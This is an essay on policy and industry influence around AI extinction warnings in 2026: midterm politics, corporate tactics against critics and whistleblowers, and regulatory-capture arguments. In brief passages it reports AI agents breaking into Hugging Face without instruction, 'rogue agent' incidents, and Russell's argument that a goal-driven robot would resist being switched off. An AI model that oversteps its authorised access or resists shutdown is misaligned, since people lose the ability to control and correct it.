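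Opposition to data centres was also widespread well before the warnings. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In November's exit poll, which covered only voters, 76% opposed one. Nazzaro and Frazin write that Democrats had taken up the issue about a year before the election, ten months before Coxon resigned.

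The campaigns fit this chronology. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included tough positions on data centres in their platforms. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated a Republican senator whom her advertisements called "Data Center Darline". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", then stopped issuing new permits for data centres, but still lost. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, said that data centres stood for voters' fears of job losses, rising energy prices and corruption by large technology companies, but he did not mention extinction.

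Newsweek tried to connect the results with politicians' views on AI. It had scored every member of Congress from sceptic to booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication (87%) were boosters. This doesn't show that supporting AI contributed to their defeats, because the article doesn't give the share of boosters among House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also about 87%, supporting AI made no difference.

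On the scorecard, Republicans and Democrats in Congress had similar average scores on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a five-point scale and Democrats 1.97. A voter could therefore choose between the parties fairly easily on data centres, but would have had to study individual candidates to vote on loss of control. Even if the warnings had persuaded millions of people, the result of a party election would have been unlikely to show it.

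Issues other than AI largely explain the result. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats, and most voters disapproved of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities opposed a data centre in their community, so many people who voted Republican must have opposed one too.

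Politicians may still act as though voters had demanded AI regulation. A senator who believes that a colleague lost his seat because of AI will be careful about AI whether or not the belief is true. In that case, the data-centre campaign may do more to advance safety legislation than the safety warnings did.

### The old Congress and the new one

The outgoing Congress sits until early January. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that it could pass his kill-switch bill before then, and he gained some influence nine days later when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post. But the AI measure with the broadest support concerned exports. In November members of both parties tried to add tighter controls on chip sales to the annual defence bill, an idea that Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported. AP reported on 4 December that testimony that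 week by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had increased the sense of urgency about regulating AI in general, which makes the effect of the September warnings still harder to measure.

On that date lawmakers had not agreed which ideas to include in a final safety bill. The leading candidates were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting and transparency rules. Lawmakers had also not settled whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether the Senate should create a new AI committee.

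The select committee had looked like one of the easier proposals in September, when most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. The Democrats' election win made it harder. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some of the Democrats due to lead House committees in January were lobbying against it to protect their committees' powers. Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled it out in October. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said what he thinks of the idea. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

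The insiders' influence is perhaps easiest to see in the FRONTIER Act. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas. Lori Trahan's revised outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, which Jakub Pachocki, Amodei and the July signatories had all singled out. No other proposal from the autumn matches a specific worry of company insiders so closely. But outside researchers had also written about recursive self-improvement for decades. Trahan had not published the full text by late November, and Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not accepted the changes.

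Any bill will need Republican votes. Most legislation requires 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must find four Republicans even if they all vote together. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, united Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override one. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats might do better to build on the legislative framework the White House released in March. That framework concentrated on children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, rather than the issues Coxon resigned over.

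States face fewer obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and will gain full control of six more state governments. Their candidates mostly campaigned on data centres and digital surveillance, and the new governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on building data centres. If she carries it out, it could slow the expansion of AI in Texas more than anything Congress has considered so far, though developers could build in another state instead.

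## How do companies deflect outside criticism, and does it work against insiders?

Companies can deflect criticism by saying that the critic doesn't understand the technology, that the harm is hypothetical, that China will win the AI race, or that the industry has already promised to behave responsibly. They can also fund research by people who share their views, campaign against politicians who listen to critics, or make it expensive for critics to speak. Companies developed most of these methods in arguments with outsiders. Insiders are much harder to dismiss as ignorant, but the company may control their jobs, their shares and what their contracts let them say, which gives it leverage it doesn't have over a professor.

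### What policy experts had seen companies do

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked experts how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews, one with a group, in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the experts were in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

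| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private |
| Academic capture | 10 | Industry money, computing power and jobs affect what academics study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise favourable ones |
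| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical skill, or like being near famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the news that officials read |

The numbers show how many interviews identified each channel as important, not how often companies use it or succeed with it. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Most did not think regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry instead of the public, had already happened in American AI policy.

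Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for similar behaviour in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 articles, published between 2023 and 2025 around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Influence over how people talk about AI was among the most common categories. The usual justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation.

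The count includes such statements as signs of capture, but some of the people who make them are just giving their opinion, and regulation does sometimes stifle innovation. Looking at what the company was replying to helps show whether an argument is a deflection.

### "They don't understand how it works"

One expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who oppose regulation describe outside critics as "old" and out of date, and praise "the builders", who supposedly aren't worried because they know how AI works. This can persuade a senator who has never trained a model when the critic is a philosopher.

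Google tried a similar tactic against an insider in December 2020. Jeff Dean, who then ran its AI research, told staff that the paper at the centre of Timnit Gebru's departure had ignored too much relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient. He may have been right about the efficiency work. But Gebru, unlike an outside critic, had colleagues who knew how Google normally reviewed papers. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, said publicly that reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, and an academic conference published the paper the following March.

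By 2026, the argument that critics don't understand AI had become almost useless against warnings of extinction. It depends on the people who build AI being unworried, and more than a thousand of them had signed the July letter. Anthropic could hardly have called Jacob Coxon ignorant after its own head of alignment science had publicly agreed with him about the danger. A company can still fairly object that training models doesn't qualify anyone to predict how governments or armies will behave, but that objection applies to its executives too.

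### "The harm is speculative"

Critics who warn of a disaster that has never happened can't point to an example, so a company that demands evidence before regulation can hold out until the disaster happens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares this with a "deny and delay" playbook that helped postpone regulation in earlier policy debates until long after the public needed it.

The 2024 argument over California's Senate Bill 1047 shows how hard it can be to tell delay from reasonable caution. Under the bill, developers who spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to adopt a safety plan against catastrophic harm. It would also have protected employees who reported dangerous models. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

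In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the idea that there was "no problem here to solve" and agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and contrasted this bill with others he had signed that dealt with "specific, known risks". He also objected that the bill covered models according to their cost and size, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

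Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), had tried to supply some evidence in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which they sent to Newsom and legislative leaders on 22 August. They listed specific failures at the company, including a major security breach. They conceded that none of these had caused catastrophic harm, and explained that truly dangerous systems did not exist yet. Their inside knowledge was good evidence that OpenAI could be careless, but it could not show what a much more capable model would do, which was what Newsom wanted evidence about.

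Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. During that year he commissioned a report from academic experts, which suggests that his request for evidence was sincere, though developers also gained an extra year and a weaker law.

The incidents of summer 2026 made it much harder to call rogue AI agents hypothetical. Extinction is still a forecast, and Coxon himself said that current models could not cause it. Companies can therefore still deflect insiders' warnings about extinction by calling the harm speculative, but this works badly when insiders describe something that has already gone wrong.

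### China, Washington and promises

On 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that the federal government should regulate them. Kwon wrote that federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of China, while the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

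Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety plans against chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He didn't argue that the plans themselves were a bad idea.

Saunders and Kokotajlo replied the next day. They wrote that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful regulation, and that if it ever did, it could override California's law. They argued that companies could not escape the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in the state, and that OpenAI had also talked about leaving Europe over the AI Act but had stayed. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than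 harm. According to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*, OpenAI told Business Insider that it strongly disagreed with their "mischaracterization of our position". It also repeated its case for federal rules.

OpenAI's preference for federal rules seems real, since the company was the strongest supporter of the Senate's talks in 2026. It is less clear that OpenAI's letter arguing for federal rules led to the veto of SB 1047. Governor Newsom wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which is close to the opposite of what Kwon had argued in the letter.

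The argument about China works almost as well against insiders as against outsiders, because someone who trains models in San Francisco has no special knowledge of what a lab in Beijing will do if Americans slow down. Many insiders, including Dario Amodei, also worry about losing ground to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson could therefore cite competition with China to reject a moratorium without disputing anything Coxon had said.

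The argument about competition with China is much stronger against some proposals than others. A long American pause could give Chinese developers time to catch up, but protecting employees who report dangers probably would not.

Voluntary commitments are different, because insiders can be the most damaging witnesses against them. Kwon pointed to the promises OpenAI had made at the White House in 2023 and to President Biden's executive order. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the order, though he presumably meant the promises. President Trump revoked the order five months later, removing one of the safeguards Kwon had offered as a reason not to pass a state law.

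Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that SB 1047 mostly required what developers had already promised to do, and would let the public check whether they did it. An outsider could have made that argument, but Saunders and Kokotajlo also alleged that GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures. Microsoft, which had run the Indian trial, first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. Outsiders often need an employee to tell them when a company breaks a promise. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so the public will depend on employees and auditors to learn whether companies follow it.

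### Paying for research, lobbyists and elections

Industry funding can influence academic research even when companies don't tell researchers what to write. Universities often can't afford the computing power to study large models, so their researchers work with companies and choose questions that suit those companies. Companies can also look for academics who already share their views and give them money or a seat on an advisory board. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies do this "rather than paying them to change their view". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* cites evidence that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company.

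A company can counter a professor's criticism with a professor who takes its side, because the public then sees two experts who disagree. This works less well against an insider who reports what happened at the company, because the sympathetic professor wasn't there. Insiders have a bigger conflict of interest than either professor, since a frontier developer pays their whole salary, but that conflict matters less when they criticise the developer.

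Companies also pay for access to politicians. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. They also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Insiders who warn the public rarely have lobbyists, and a post with 100 million views doesn't get them into the meetings where a committee rewrites a bill.

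The largest political spending has gone to elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among others. It copied a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its advertisements covered subjects such as immigration and the economy, and some did not mention AI.

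Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the newspaper that the group supported "a smart national regulatory framework for AI" that would create jobs, protect consumers and beat China. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry's power, thought the real purpose was to frighten politicians out of regulating AI. Both could be true, since money spent against one legislator can also be a warning to others.

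That legislator was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI safety and ran for Congress in 2026. Think Big, a committee funded mostly by Leading the Future, spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. He lost the Democratic primary in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic, had spent $15 million to help him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Since Public First outspent Think Big, money can't be the whole explanation for his loss.

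In the general election, Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. These results are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in close races lost, including Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, on whom it spent more than $4.1 million. By then the industry's support had become a liability. In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign".

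Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, which gives no reason. The warnings from Coxon and Amodei that month and the anger over data centres may have played a part. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

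An election committee can do little to Coxon because he isn't running for office, but it can make politicians hesitate to act on what he says. Some insiders, though, can pay for their own campaigns, which most outside critics can't.

### Subpoenas and exit agreements

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small non-profit campaigning for SB 53. Calvin described the visit publicly on 10 October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, had received a similar demand and said it later made insurers unwilling to cover his organisation. NBC News found at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas.

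OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode. Calvin said Musk was not funding it. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk's money, but that doesn't easily justify asking for messages about a state bill.

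Subpoenas work best against small organisations, which have to spend time and legal fees even on one that produces nothing. They may also discourage insiders, since a former employee might decide not to write to activists if he knows a court could order them to hand over his messages. But the subpoenas embarrassed OpenAI among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

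Exit agreements work only on insiders. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI expected departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to her report, as quoted by Willison, anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Employees normally expect to keep vested shares when they leave, so keeping the freedom to criticise OpenAI could mean losing money they thought was already theirs.

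Sam Altman apologised, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". A few days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. They were responsible for what they signed, even if they had not read every clause.

OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not, according to a memo quoted in *OpenAI fallout*. It also said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork and release people from existing promises. The threat had worked even though OpenAI never carried it out. Nobody can say how many people stayed silent because of it, and the secrecy clause was designed to keep that number hidden.

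That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made employees waive their federal whistleblower rights (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to Altman, concerned that the agreements might stop employees from talking to regulators (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024).

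The agreements eventually did OpenAI more harm than the criticism they were meant to prevent. The Markup reports that California legislators strengthened the whistleblower clauses of SB 1047 in June 2024, shortly after the Vox revelations and the "Right to Warn" letter.

### Junior, disgruntled or looking for attention

A company that can't dismiss an insider as uninformed can still say that they know less than they claim. Facebook, now Meta, did this to Frances Haugen in October 2021, after she told the US Senate that the company put profit before its users' safety. A spokeswoman said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This may all have been true, but it didn't help Facebook much, because Haugen had copied thousands of pages of internal research that senators could read for themselves,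 whatever her seniority.

Coxon was more exposed than Haugen to this kind of reply. He was young and new to Anthropic, and he published no documents, so his seniority and motives mattered more than hers did. He was lucky that more senior colleagues backed him up. A junior employee is in a much weaker position when his colleagues are afraid to confirm his accusation.

The charge of self-promotion is almost impossible to disprove, because any warning that people hear also brings attention to the person who gave it. An employer can help make the charge of being disgruntled true by firing the critic. An employee who resigns over safety has usually given something up, but one who has been fired has a grievance, whatever he thought before, and listeners will reasonably wonder how much of his criticism comes from it.

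### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that a memo he sent the board about weak security was a large part of why OpenAI fired him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

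A similar dispute began around the start of October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on safety, and the other two on alignment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI accused the three of handling sensitive information outside approved procedures, including in work that involved an outside organisation, but did not say what the information was.

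Dugan, who covered the New York City Council hearing of 5 October for the Journal, wrote that the researchers were fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. When council members asked about the firings, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether sharing information was the reason. She said the company had strong policies against retaliation.

The three researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives their side. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he did it. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them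 for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The researchers warned in the letter that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

OpenAI answered on 9 October with a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also praised the three researchers' work and said they were finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The BBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’* had reported that it understood the reason to be how the researchers handled information, not that they raised concerns, but it did not identify its source.

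The public can't tell which account is right. The two sides may even agree on most of the facts, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. It would help to know what information the three had shared, whether the rule was clear at the time, and whether OpenAI had punished other employees who did the same. OpenAI knows the answers but has chosen to keep them private. Employers often have good reasons for such privacy, but it leaves the public unable to check OpenAI's explanation.

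A dismissal can make the remaining employees more cautious even if they don't know who was right. An alignment researcher who reads that a colleague lost his job over his contact with an evaluator will probably ask a lawyer before sending the evaluator anything. Dismissals are therefore more effective at preventing future warnings than at discrediting earlier ones. In the short term, they backfired on OpenAI by putting three little-known researchers in the news around the world.

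### What protection does a whistleblower have?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is probably the strongest protection in the United States for employees who report dangers from frontier AI. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of such a catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues responsible for investigating the problem.

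The law would therefore have done little for Coxon. He trained models, spoke to the public, and worried about the whole industry rather than a specific danger at Anthropic. Korbak's work was closer to what the law covers, but METR is a private organisation, and the law does not list outside evaluators among those an employee may safely report to.

Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category matters most because much of what worries AI researchers is legal. It is doubtful whether the bill would protect someone who talks to METR, since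 it is meant for reports to the government or to managers.

Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November. Hardly anyone in Congress argues in public that companies should be free to punish whistleblowers. Protection has been hard to pass partly because it has become tied to a more divisive proposal. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft bill from June 2026 that combined whistleblower protection with a three-year block on state laws about AI development, so legislators who wanted the protection had to accept the block too.

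### Yann LeCun and honest disagreement

Some people who reject warnings about AI takeover are not deflecting criticism. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from sceptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. The distinction is useful, but the survey then sorts sceptical arguments by type of "mistaken thinking", which assumes that the sceptics are wrong. A fairer test is whether people answer the claim being made and keep the same view when their interests change.

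Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company. He thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they learn mainly from text and lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a good model of the physical world. He also argues that humans wish to dominate because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent, and that a machine has the objectives people give it. He expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, by building it and fixing the faults they find.

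He sees a greater danger in a few companies controlling the technology. He argues that AI systems will "mediate all of our information diet", according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state. This view served Meta's interests when it was giving its models away, and his doubts about language models serve those of his new company, which is developing an alternative to them. But he held both views before he changed jobs, and he has defended them in detail against people who know the subject as well as he does.

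Stuart Russell made the best-known reply to Yann LeCun in a public exchange in 2019. He argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that engineers could add safeguards to the robot's objectives, and would be very foolish not to. They disagree about whether people can specify a machine's objectives well enough. Samuel Marks of Anthropic says that developers have no reliable method for setting a model's aims, which favours Russell's position as long as that remains true.

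The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both Russell and LeCun. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being asked to and without any sign of seeking power for its own sake, as Russell's argument would predict. But people noticed, stopped them and began to fix the faults, which is how LeCun expects safety to improve. His position depends on mistakes staying small enough to correct as AI becomes more capable. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object that nobody knows how quickly that could change. LeCun's long experience of building AI doesn't settle the question, because Hinton has as much experience and disagrees with him.

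## Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

When an executive warns that AI could kill everyone, many people assume that his company stands to gain in at least one of three ways. The warning may advertise the product, since anything that could kill everyone must be very capable. It may help win rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a small rival can't. Or it may keep politicians busy with a future catastrophe while the company avoids responsibility for the harm its products do now.

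People often make all three charges at once, although they don't fit together very well. A company that only wants publicity doesn't need a law. One that wants to keep rivals out needs a demanding law, and one that wants to avoid lawsuits needs a lenient one.

### Does fear sell AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The company lost little revenue by holding the model back, since it had no product to sell at the time, and the decision made GPT-2 far more famous than it would otherwise have been.

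The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and so helps to spread them. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects similar complaints from researchers who work on present harms. One is that talk of extinction helps the companies that cause those harms to recruit staff. The paper treats the value of such talk to companies as a real complication, but also lists it among the questions on which people in the field disagree.

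Dario Amodei's November essay provides some evidence for the point about recruitment. He writes that many of the people Anthropic hired had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then tend to take an interest in the same practice. He offers this as proof that good behaviour spreads. It also shows that a reputation for taking danger seriously is worth money in an industry where companies compete fiercely for researchers.

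If alarm were good advertising, most sellers of AI would use it, but many play down the risks instead. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. The insiders of September 2026 also said that today's models, which their companies were selling, posed little or no risk of extinction. Warning about later models would be an odd way to advertise the current ones, although it might still impress investors who are buying a share of the later ones.

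### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance behind American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could publicly quote the Baptists while privately taking the bootleggers' money. Yandle thought regulation tended to last when both kinds of supporter wanted it.

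The two groups may want the same law but care about different parts of it. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmentalists got a stricter law, and the scrubber requirement let mines in the East that produced high-sulphur coal keep their customers.

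The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in June 2023. In his version, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted government protection from start-ups and free models. Andreessen invests in start-ups and later helped to fund the super PAC Leading the Future, so he had an interest in the argument too. He also assumed that the Baptists and the bootleggers were different people, but Amodei may be both.

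Economists have shown that a company might want a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in a paper published the same year as Yandle's. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in audits and legal work. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. If the smaller company was making a profit of $15 million a year, it now loses $5 million a year and may close.

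Suppose the rival does close, and customers worth $50 million a year move to the large company, which keeps 40% of the extra revenue as profit. The large company gains $20 million, the same amount the law costs it. If two such rivals close, it gains $40 million and is $20 million better off than without the law.

An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would reverse the result. Both small rivals would survive, while the large company would still pay $20 million a year. So when a big developer supports a bill, the first thing to check is whether small developers have to comply.

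Costs of this size would matter little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Training a frontier model is also so expensive that another $20 million would deter few of the companies that can afford to try. If frontier developers do gain from regulation, they are more likely to gain from a licence that newcomers struggle to get, or from limits on open models, which can't be recalled once the public has downloaded them.

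Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against the AI companies, compares them with the American meat industry in 1906. The large Chicago meatpackers already supported federal inspection because it helped them sell in Europe. They fought mainly to make taxpayers pay for it, and they won. Smaller packers had to meet the same requirements with less money. The story shows how an established company can profit from a safety law. Such a law can also protect the public, but the story leaves out whether the meat became safer.

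### The people who make the charge

Some of the accusers know the industry well. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, said that large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei by name of seeking regulatory capture. Their expertise gave Ng and LeCun no special knowledge of their competitors' motives, and Meta was then giving its models away.

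The best-known dispute of this kind came in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay comparing people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are real creatures. The essay was far more about the strangeness of AI systems than about legislation. David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups.

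Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them. He added that Anthropic had supported an exemption from California's SB 53 for developers with annual revenue below $500 million. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* confirms that the bill was aimed only at companies with highly capable models, to spare smaller providers. This is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its larger rivals, or any start-up that might become one.

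Republicans in Congress returned to the subject after Amodei's essay of September 2026. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) quotes Brad Knott of North Carolina, who distrusted large companies that want to use "big government to suppress competition". Troy Downing of Montana, who had founded a software company, said that any of the executives could stop the work in his own company, "so there's something else going on there". Jay Obernolte of California disagreed with them and wanted Congress to act before a disaster like Chernobyl.

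Knott and President Trump can't both be right about the same rules. Knott distrusted the executives because the rules would enrich them, while Trump, judging by the post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), distrusted them because the rules would ruin them. Downing's inference is also too quick, because it doesn't account for the prisoner's dilemma.

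### Present harms and lawsuits

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to fix present harms. Swoboda and colleagues, who discuss this and similar arguments, reply that many people who warn of extinction, including academics and campaigners, have no such interest, and that a rise in investment could pay for work on both present and future problems. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign in their experiments that warnings of catastrophe distract readers from present harms.

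These replies concern how the warnings affected the debate. They don't settle whether a particular company uses a warning to avoid lawsuits, which requires looking at what the company says about liability. Representative Ro Khanna raised the subject on the day of Amodei's September essay. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), he compares AI executives to a priesthood that speaks Latin to keep everyone else in the dark, and calls for mandatory liability and criminal penalties, neither of which was among Amodei's three steps.

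### What each motive predicts

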